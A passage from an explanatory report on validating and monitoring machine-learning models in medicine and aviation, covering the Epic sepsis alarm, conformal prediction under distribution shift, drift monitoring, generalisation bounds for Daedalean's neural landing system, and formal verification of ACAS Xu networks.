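| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and those of the 2021 test. This leak of clinicians' suspicions into the inputs would inflate the results even in the hospitals that supplied the training data, so it is not a distribution shift. Those hospitals could have found the leak by leaving out late predictions.

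Differences between patients also affected the model's performance. In another study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, the inputs limit the model's accuracy, and adjusting for the patient mix would not remove that limit.

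Hospitals also differ in how they work, for example in how quickly they run blood tests. Epic advises against using the revised model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, as a result, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at four health systems had no usable score before onset. They excluded those patients, so at the 60% sensitivity they used for Michigan, the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

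### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, which hospitals can train on their own records. It also uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped to choose, according to an Epic spokesperson (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it without local training. The table compares their results with those of Wong and Dutta, with thresholds set to catch about 60% of the scored cases:

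| Health system | Visits | With sepsis | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts, Boston area (no local training) | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

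The new version performed better than the original at all four of Wong's sites, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 had switched. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

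The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they used only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Calibration also remained poor, with an expected calibration error of 5 percentage points even though only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

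The AUCs in the table use one score per visit, usually the highest, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong's team also assessed individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours. The size of the drop therefore depends on the method and perhaps on local training.

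Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period after each alert, such as eight hours. In Tuttle's data, this reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule together with the model.

Better prediction does not show that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of the Epic model that suggested better outcomes, with 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis may find more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

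### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction adapts prediction sets to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common at the new site. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, base the weights on the density ratio w(x), which is how common input x is at the new site divided by how common it is in the calibration data. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the n calibration scores and the new case equal weights of 1/(n + 1). In the weighted version, calibration case i gets

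p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x))

and the new case gets w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to the target coverage. If they never reach it, the prediction set has to contain every answer.

In an earlier example, coverage was 90% overall, but 95% for one group of patients and 70% for another. Suppose the first group is a hospital's general patients and the second its cancer patients, with 80 and 20 of them in the calibration set. At a second hospital where half the patients have cancer, coverage would be only 82.5%. Weighting the calibration patients by the density ratio gives each general patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each cancer patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so a cancer patient counts four times as much as a general one. This raises the threshold enough to restore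 90% coverage for the second hospital's mix, perhaps with 98% for general patients and 82% for cancer patients.

The price is less certainty about the threshold. A common formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives 100² / 156.25 = 64, so coverage varies about as much as it would with 64 unweighted patients. But if some type of patient were more than about 11 times as common at the new hospital, a new patient of that type would carry more than 10% of the total weight, and the prediction set would contain every answer.

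Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. After they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of cases. Weighting with the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

The true ratio is rarely known in practice, but it can be estimated without labels. The developer trains a classifier to tell whether a case came from the old or the new site. If it gives a case probability p of coming from the new site, the estimated weight is p / (1 − p). In the wing experiment, this gave 91.0% coverage. One type of classifier sometimes assigned p = 1, which made the weight infinite, so the team capped the probabilities. The revised sepsis model has 66 inputs, compared with only five in the wing data, so its ratio would be much harder to estimate.

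Even with the correct ratio, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for the particular calibration set a developer has. In one example, a small group is 21 times as common in the new data and everything else is almost unchanged. Bounds that depend on the largest ratio treat the whole calibration set as if it were 1/21 of its actual size.

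A hospital adopting the sepsis alarm could have used this method from the first day, since it needs only the new patients' records and labelled cases from elsewhere. But it would have corrected only for the different mix of patients. It assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk everywhere, which is false if hospitals define sepsis differently or order antibiotics at different times. A similar method for label shift, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), weights cases by how much more or less common their outcome is in the new hospital. It could adjust for a higher rate of sepsis, but only if septic patients had similar records in both hospitals. Neither method would have improved the AUC. Because the model barely separates septic patients from the rest, many prediction sets would have contained both "sepsis" and "no sepsis".

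### Adjusting after each error

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the prediction sets after every case. Let α be the permitted error rate, such as 0.1, and α_t the rate used to build the set for case t. Let err_t be 1 if that set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The update is

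α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger, and a correct set raises it slightly. This is a run with γ = 0.05:

| Case | α_t | Calibration scores below the threshold | Result | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Right | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Missed | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Missed | −0.030 |
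| 5 | −0.030 | No threshold: every answer included | Right | −0.025 |

After three misses in a row, α_t is negative and the set contains every possible answer. This lasts for six cases, until α_t returns to zero.

The same mechanism proves the long-run guarantee. When α_t is below 0 the set cannot miss, so α_t rises again. When it is above 1 the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t after T cases is its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t, that sum must also stay within limits. Dividing by T gives

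|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a starting value of 0.1, the right side is 181/T. The share of misses must then be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 2 points after 10,000. A larger step size tightens this bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, the method with a fixed 10% error rate failed to maintain coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive method kept coverage close to 90%. They chose the four shares in their main chart because the fixed method failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method worked on all 12 shares they examined.

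The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so even a method that listed every answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would satisfy it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) therefore adds bounds for shorter periods. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) examines how much prediction error the long-run requirement adds.

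The method also needs the true answer for each case soon after the prediction. For share prices, it is available the next day, but a hospital may have to wait until discharge to confirm that a patient never developed sepsis. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) adds that such methods correct themselves only after errors have occurred, which is too late for some uses.

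Overall coverage would also have been the wrong target for the sepsis alarm, because only 7% of the Michigan stays involved sepsis and answering "no sepsis" every time would have given 93% coverage. The hospital could have run the updates only on patients who turned out to have sepsis. But even if all 2,552 labels had arrived promptly, the bound would guarantee the miss rate only to within 7 percentage points. Adaptive sets could not have made the model detect sepsis earlier, though they could have shown staff how uncertain its predictions were.

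### An alarm for the alarm

A hospital could also monitor the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit. But frequent checks produce false alarms, just as testing many versions of a program on the same patients lets some pass by luck. With a 5% risk of a false alarm at each weekly check, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solves this with a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. The test responds only to changes in the data that increase the error. It works like a bet against the model. Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate of at most 50%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.3 for each sepsis case the model misses and by 0.7 for each one it catches. If the true miss rate is exactly 50%, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1,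 so the score is not expected to grow, and at a lower miss rate it is expected to shrink.

Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the hospital checks after every patient for years. The hospital raises the alarm at 20, so its total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%.

At the 67% miss rate found in 2021, the score would reach 20 after about 50 sepsis cases on average. The Michigan hospitals had about eight cases a day, so they could have been warned about a week after launch, plus the time to confirm the cases. Of the three methods, this one would have helped most, because it works whether the errors come from different patients, different practices or a flawed model. But it would not have identified the cause or repaired the model.

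The hospital would have needed reliable labels and a rule to count only alerts that came before clinicians acted. Otherwise the leak would have made the monitor's results look good too. The alarm can also bias the labels, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's launch, which is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff during their test. After launch, doctors could review a random sample of records, including those of patients who had no alert.

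Other methods reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimates which cases the model is likely to get wrong and raises an alarm if they become more common. This works only if the estimates remain accurate after the shift, and a change in the definition of sepsis would not show up in the inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with predicted ones, which would suit a hospital that can review only some records.

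### Cases that the data never reached

Reweighting also fails for patients of a type that the calibration data do not contain, because there is nothing to give more weight to. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring how common such gaps are before launch. The developer divides possible inputs into types, or states, such as combinations of diagnosis and age group. The blind-spot mass is the probability that a new case belongs to a state with fewer than τ examples in the data:

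B_n(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x with fewer than τ examples among the n cases

For τ = 1, this is the probability of a state that never appeared in the data. The Good–Turing method estimates it as the number of states seen exactly once divided by n. If 1,000 admissions include 120 diagnoses that occur only once, about 12% of future admissions should have a diagnosis that is not in the data.

Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. This figure is less informative than it seems, because finer states always raise it and there is no obvious right level of detail. They divided the admissions by detailed diagnosis code, and with so few admissions, most codes would have only a handful of examples. The reported results also use each state's observed frequency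 instead of the Good–Turing estimate, so states absent from the data get a probability of zero, even though the method was meant to reveal those states.

A model trained on few examples of a rare combination can still handle it well if it has learned from similar ones. Pal and colleagues describe a "coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling", but their formula only averages accuracy over common and rare states, so it sets no ceiling unless accuracy on the rare ones is known. Measuring coverage is more useful for deciding which data to collect next. Counting training cases by ward and illness could have shown a cancer hospital that the sepsis model was trained on few patients like its own. But a model trained on millions of such patients could still have relied on their doctors' antibiotic orders to predict sepsis.

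## A neural network that guides aircraft to the runway

Hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outsiders had tested it. In aviation, a regulator has to accept the evidence for a safety-critical system before it may fly. Daedalean, a Swiss company, has worked with two regulators on what that evidence could be for a neural network. Its main example is a landing system that uses a camera to find the runway for small aircraft.

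The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first joint study in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which ended in 2021. A third project, with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), included test flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on those flights in detail.

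The camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds the runway, and a second receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, but it needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one far away. A filter smooths the results over time. The second network is an ensemble of four networks, each of which also estimates its own uncertainty.

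### The test flights

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna carried the system on two flights over Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues count 18 approaches in their summary but plot 20 in an appendix. On the first approach, the system detected the runway from 1.9 nautical miles away, and its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent.

Other approaches went less well. The system lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns, because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Twice, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance. In the evening, it did not detect a runway that FAA pilots could see. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

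The most serious failures came on the second flight, when the system twice locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. With two failures in 20 approaches, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 1% to 32%. The team had switched off its unfinished check for unfamiliar images, and reports that a later version easily recognises this situation.

### Errors on new runways

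The team trained the second network on most of about 200,000 labelled photographs and 30,000 synthetic images, and held back several groups of images. The table shows errors in one of the six numbers, the height in the image of the point where the runway's edges would meet. If the network's uncertainty estimates were right, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one predicted standard deviation.

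| Images held back | Median error | 95% of errors below | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from training approaches | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
| Other approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Other approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Other approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

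The median error was ten times as large on new runways as on the random frames, and the network greatly underestimated it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways. A developer who tested only on random held-out frames would have missed this, because some of those frames came a fraction of a second before or after a training image.

### Bounds from the training data

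A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. A tight bound would let a developer guarantee performance without collecting a test set.

The simplest version extends the correction for a company that tries 20 versions of a program on the same patients. Suppose training picks one of M possible models, and the developer fixed the list before seeing the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality can limit the error of each model with a permitted error probability of δ/M. With probability at least 1 − δ, all M models then satisfy

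R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where R̂(f) is the average loss on the n training cases. This is the finite-class bound. With 20 models, 200,000 independent images and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.4 percentage points.

Each network in Daedalean's ensemble has about 2.25 million parameters. If a computer stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, the number of possible networks, M, is 2^72,000,000, and ln M is about 50 million. An image counts as wrong if the network's error on it exceeds a chosen limit. With 200,000 training images, the bound on the gap is √(50,000,000 / 400,000), or about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing, and researchers call it vacuous. Reducing the bound to five percentage points would take ten billion independent images. A trained operator needs 20 seconds to label each image, so one person working without a break would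 need more than 6,000 years to label them all.

Capacity bounds replace the number of models with a measure of their flexibility. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into two classes in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row. It cannot do this for any four points, so its VC dimension is 3. One form of the bound, for n ≥ d, is

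R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(2d ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a straight line and 200,000 images, the gap is about two percentage points. For common neural networks, d is at least roughly the number of parameters, so here it would be in the millions. That is more than the number of images, so the bound is vacuous again.

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. A bound that holds for every network in the family must also hold for that one, so it cannot be tight for any network with a low training error.

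### Bounds that depend on what training found

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by taking account of the network that training actually produced. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a distribution P over the parameters before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average R under Q ≤ average R̂ under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

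The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the distribution. If the data changed the parameters very little, the network cannot have memorised much.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applied this to a small network that sorts handwritten digits into two classes. The network had about 470,000 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images. The divergence was 5,144, so the formula above gives a gap of 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. The training error was 2.8%, and a sharper form of the inequality gave an upper bound of 16.1% on the true error. The test error was 3.4%. The bound applies to a network that draws its parameters at random from Q, whereas a developer would normally install one with fixed parameters.

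Another approach is to compress the trained network. If a developer can describe it in K bits, using a code chosen in advance, K × ln 2 replaces ln M in the finite-class bound. For a gap of five percentage points with 200,000 images, Daedalean's network, which takes up 9 million bytes uncompressed, would have to fit into about 180 bytes.

Compression bounds for large networks are therefore loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guarantees just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%. The guaranteed accuracy is well above chance for 1,000 classes, but much too low for deciding whether an aircraft may land.

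Language models add a difficulty because their usual loss, log loss, has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped it in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by mixing a small amount of random guessing into every prediction. They also restricted training to a small, highly compressible set of changes. These two steps gave non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion parameters, but the compressed models wrote poor text. Each document also counted as a single case in the bounds, because its words depend on each other.

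A follow-up by the same group, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points* (2024), handled that dependence with martingales, the mathematics behind the betting test for the sepsis alarm. This let it count every token (a word or part of a word) as a data point, and its bounds were non-vacuous for a model with 70 billion parameters. The bounds limit the model's average loss when it predicts a fresh next token after the contexts in its training data, but not how often its answers are false.

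A bound can also mislead someone comparing two networks. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in 2024, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network that looks safer by those measures tends to do worse on new data.

### A bound from a million test images

For these reasons, Balduzzi and colleagues recommend bounds based on test data for the performance figures. They suggest using bounds based on training data to check whether a network is too complex. The project had no test set because the system was still being designed, so they calculated what they could have guaranteed with a million test images if the errors had matched those on the held-back images.

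They divided each error by the network's predicted standard deviation and assumed that the results follow a normal distribution. With a chance of about one in 100 million of being wrong, the true average then lies within

5.7 × σ / √n

of the observed one. With a cautious σ of 5 and a million images, this is 0.03 predicted standard deviations. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

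This is a tight limit on the average error, but a crash is more likely to come from a rare large error. If the errors are normally distributed, one more than six standard deviations from the average occurs about twice in a billion images. Without that assumption, the average and standard deviation imply only that such errors occur in at most 1 in 36 images. The team's plots showed that the errors deviated from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, where the assumption matters most.

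The calculation also left out one runway because the network's errors there were biased. The team attributes the bias to a lack of training data, which is probably right. But a pilot may well land at another runway for which the network lacked data, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

### From one image to one flight hour

Aviation safety limits are usually stated per flight hour. The system guides the aircraft from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway. At 75 knots this takes about 80 seconds, or 490 images. If each flight hour included one approach and a single bad image could cause a crash, keeping crashes below one per billion hours would allow at most one bad image in 490 billion.

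The system does not need to be that accurate, because it does not act on single images. The tracking software drops a runway only after several images in a row without a detection. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 10% of images and the misses are independent. Over five minutes, or 1,800 images, the probability of ten misses in a row is about

1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1^10 ≈ 0.00000016

If five misses were enough to lose the runway, the probability would be 1.6%. Waiting for five more images therefore appears to make the system 100,000 times more reliable.

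As with the No Entry signs on the taxiway, this depends on the misses being independent. Suppose they instead last for three-second periods, or 18 images at a time, and still affect 10% of images. Five minutes contain 100 three-second periods, so the probability of losing the runway at least once is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%.

A correlation time of three seconds is realistic, because the second network's errors had correlation times between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds on the training approaches, though Balduzzi and colleagues did not measure this for the detector. With a three-second correlation time, a million images provide only as much information as about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin of 0.03 in the previous calculation becomes 0.12. Even that margin is optimistic for new runways, because all images of one runway can share an error and the team's photographs came from only 14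 airports.

Cima and colleagues explain why errors in successive images can be either independent or related. If a tiny detail in one image causes an error, the network will probably process the next image correctly. But if the aircraft is in conditions for which there was little training data, the errors continue as long as those conditions last. Overall averages can hide such conditions, so Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately in different parts of the operating range.

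### What filtering adds

The landing system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's position from its previous motion and combines that prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the lower estimated uncertainty. This works well against independent noise. Averaging 12 measurements reduces the typical error by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, if their errors are independent, but not at all if the errors are identical.

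In simulations of two approaches, the unfiltered positions were noisy, especially on a curved path. A two-second moving average removed much of the noise but left some outliers. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers as well. However, the team drew an independent error for each image, so the filter would help less in flight than it did in the simulations.

One test flight had an error that no filter of this kind can remove. The database had the wrong width for a runway, so in every image the system underestimated both the distance to the runway and the height above it. The estimated angle of descent was still right, because it does not depend on the width.

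### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The limit for a failure that could destroy a large aircraft is one per billion flight hours. US guidance allows one per million for simple single-engine aircraft. By the rule of three, showing the stricter rate with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly those hours, and a significant change to the network would restart the count.

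Recorded images do not solve the problem, because the million test images would come from roughly 2,000 approaches. If the system did not fail in any of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be one approach in about 680, and even this assumes the approaches are independent.

Engineers normally reach such low rates by combining components. If two channels each fail once in 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing the rate for one channel would take about 95,000 hours without a failure, which is expensive but possible. But if one in every thousand failures has a cause that affects both channels, such as low sun, the joint rate is about 32 times the limit.

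In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system with three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. The extra cameras protect against a dirty lens but not against fog, which affects all three. Daedalean's four networks could also fail together, because they have the same design and differ only in their random starting values. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to show that the networks fail in different ways.

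Another option is to prove properties of the network mathematically, as the next section describes.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection checks during operation whether the images resemble those used to build and test the system, as all of these guarantees assume.

Daedalean's system has two such checks. Conventional software tests whether the aircraft is within the intended positions and whether the image has acceptable brightness, contrast and sharpness. The second check uses the ensemble's total uncertainty, which includes the disagreement between its members, and rejects an image if this exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on runway images and on false detections collected during flights. The thresholds in the table are relative to the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images:

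| Threshold | Runway images accepted | Accepted images without a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 12.4% |

The runway images that the check wrongly rejected showed runways that were very close, very far away or hard to see. The check handled false detections well, but these results do not show that it would flag runways unlike those in training. The predicted uncertainty was far too low on the new runways in the earlier table, so a check based on it could accept images on which the network makes large errors.

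A complete check for abnormal images may be impossible, because an image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers and nobody can write down which combinations are normal. Developers therefore reduce each image to a few measurements and compare those with the expected values. Cima and colleagues point out that abnormal measurements are evidence of an abnormal image, but that an abnormal image can still have normal measurements. In their example, a system that detects other aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters whose rotors sit on a part with a similar triangular shape.

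Gaps in the training data are easier to find before a flight than during one. The FAA project divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells and had images for about 700. Many of the empty cells cover positions where it would be too dangerous to fly to collect data. The team used synthetic images to help fill the gaps, but those images may differ from what a camera would record.

### Monitors with a fallback

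Some engineers propose pairing a neural network that has no guarantees with a simpler monitor that switches to a safe fallback when something goes wrong. The standard ASTM F3269-17 describes this design for drones. One research system uses a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line, and a monitor stops the aircraft if it strays too far from the line or if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network.

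Cima and colleagues accept that a monitor with a fallback can work, but argue that it cannot in general replace guarantees for the monitored system. The fallback may be the hardest part. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on an active runway is also unsafe, and an aircraft in the air cannot stop. The monitor may also have to be as complex as the network. For example, it would need to detect aircraft itself to notice that the network has missed one. Anyone who can build a reliable monitor for that could probably build a more reliable main system with the same effort.

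Switching between systems also creates new ways to fail. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the system detects its failures, however often they occur. A landing system that abandoned every second approach would be useless to a pilot but would still meet this guarantee.

Monitors are most useful when a safe fallback exists, as it often does in landing, where the aircraft can climb away and try again. In the FAA project's hazard analysis for a fully autonomous aircraft, wrong guidance is catastrophic if nobody detects it but minor if a higher-level system does. A monitor that caught 999 of every 1,000 errors would make undetected errors 1,000 times rarer, again provided that fog or glare did not disable both systems at once.

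According to the same analysis, an independent monitor is needed to reduce the risk of undetected wrong guidance. Cima and colleagues also consider out-of-distribution detection an essential monitor, but they object to using a monitor to justify lower standards for the network. Their objection seems right for landing, where each false alarm leads to another approach with its own risks.

### What the regulators ask for

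The joint studies developed a process called learning assurance, which adds steps for data and training to the usual development of aviation software. The developer defines the operating conditions, collects data that represent them, trains the network and measures its errors on a test set. The developer may not see the test set during training, and ideally another team builds it. The developer then has to show that the network maintains its performance on the aircraft's computer, since compressing it to fit the hardware can change its outputs.

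EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, builds on this process. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not yet more advanced automation. Its objectives address the uncertainty that comes with learned models, the completeness of the data, the balance between underfitting and overfitting, and unintended behaviour. The guidance is not binding, and EASA describes it as a basis for later rules. The agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in 2025 and planned a second for 2026.

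The industry standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, has taken much longer than expected. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the joint EUROCAE and SAE committee to publish a process standard by the end of 2022. EASA still listed the work as in progress in 2024, and in 2025 Pai described the standard as unpublished.

Paul and colleagues wrote in a July 2026 report for the FAA that existing certification standards may be inadequate for systems that use machine learning. They instead organise the evidence around three "overarching properties": the specified behaviour is what the users need, the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and anything beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative route to approval, but the report is not FAA policy.

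## Proofs and sampled failure rates for collision-avoidance and braking networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to recommend one of five actions: "clear of conflict" (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the recommendations in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. As a possible replacement, they then trained 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

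Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead used formal verification in *Reluplex*, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves as required for every input in a stated region.

One of their properties requires that the network never recommend "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at high speed. The team proved this for all 42 networks the property applied to, using just under eight hours of computing in total.

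### How the solver works

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is on) and turns a negative one into 0 (the unit is off). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of on and off.

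The Reluplex solver avoids trying most combinations of on and off units. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that leads to a forbidden output. It starts with values that break some of the equations and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after it has repaired that unit five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, which can settle whether those are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

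A network with two units shows both steps. Let the input be x, the units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. Katz and colleagues look for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5:

1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. Now h₁ no longer equals max(0, x), so the solver raises x to 0.5.
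4. The second unit gives max(0, −0.5) = 0, which is the value it already has. Everything fits, and the answer is x = 0.5.

This search needed no split, but proofs often do. Suppose the task is to show that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so their ranges alone would allow y to reach 2. The solver therefore splits on the first unit. If it is on, x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0, and y = x, which is at most 1. If it is off, x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. In both cases y stays below 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Splitting on the first unit also settled the second, so the solver had two cases to check instead of four.

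### What the proofs covered

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One did not hold, because the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The solver ran out of time on another property.

A third property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. A proof or counterexample is therefore only as useful as the property being tested. The proofs also did not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

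The solver also rounds its numbers, as most software does, so its proofs could in principle be wrong. The team regularly measured the accumulated rounding error and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee correctness.

### Larger networks

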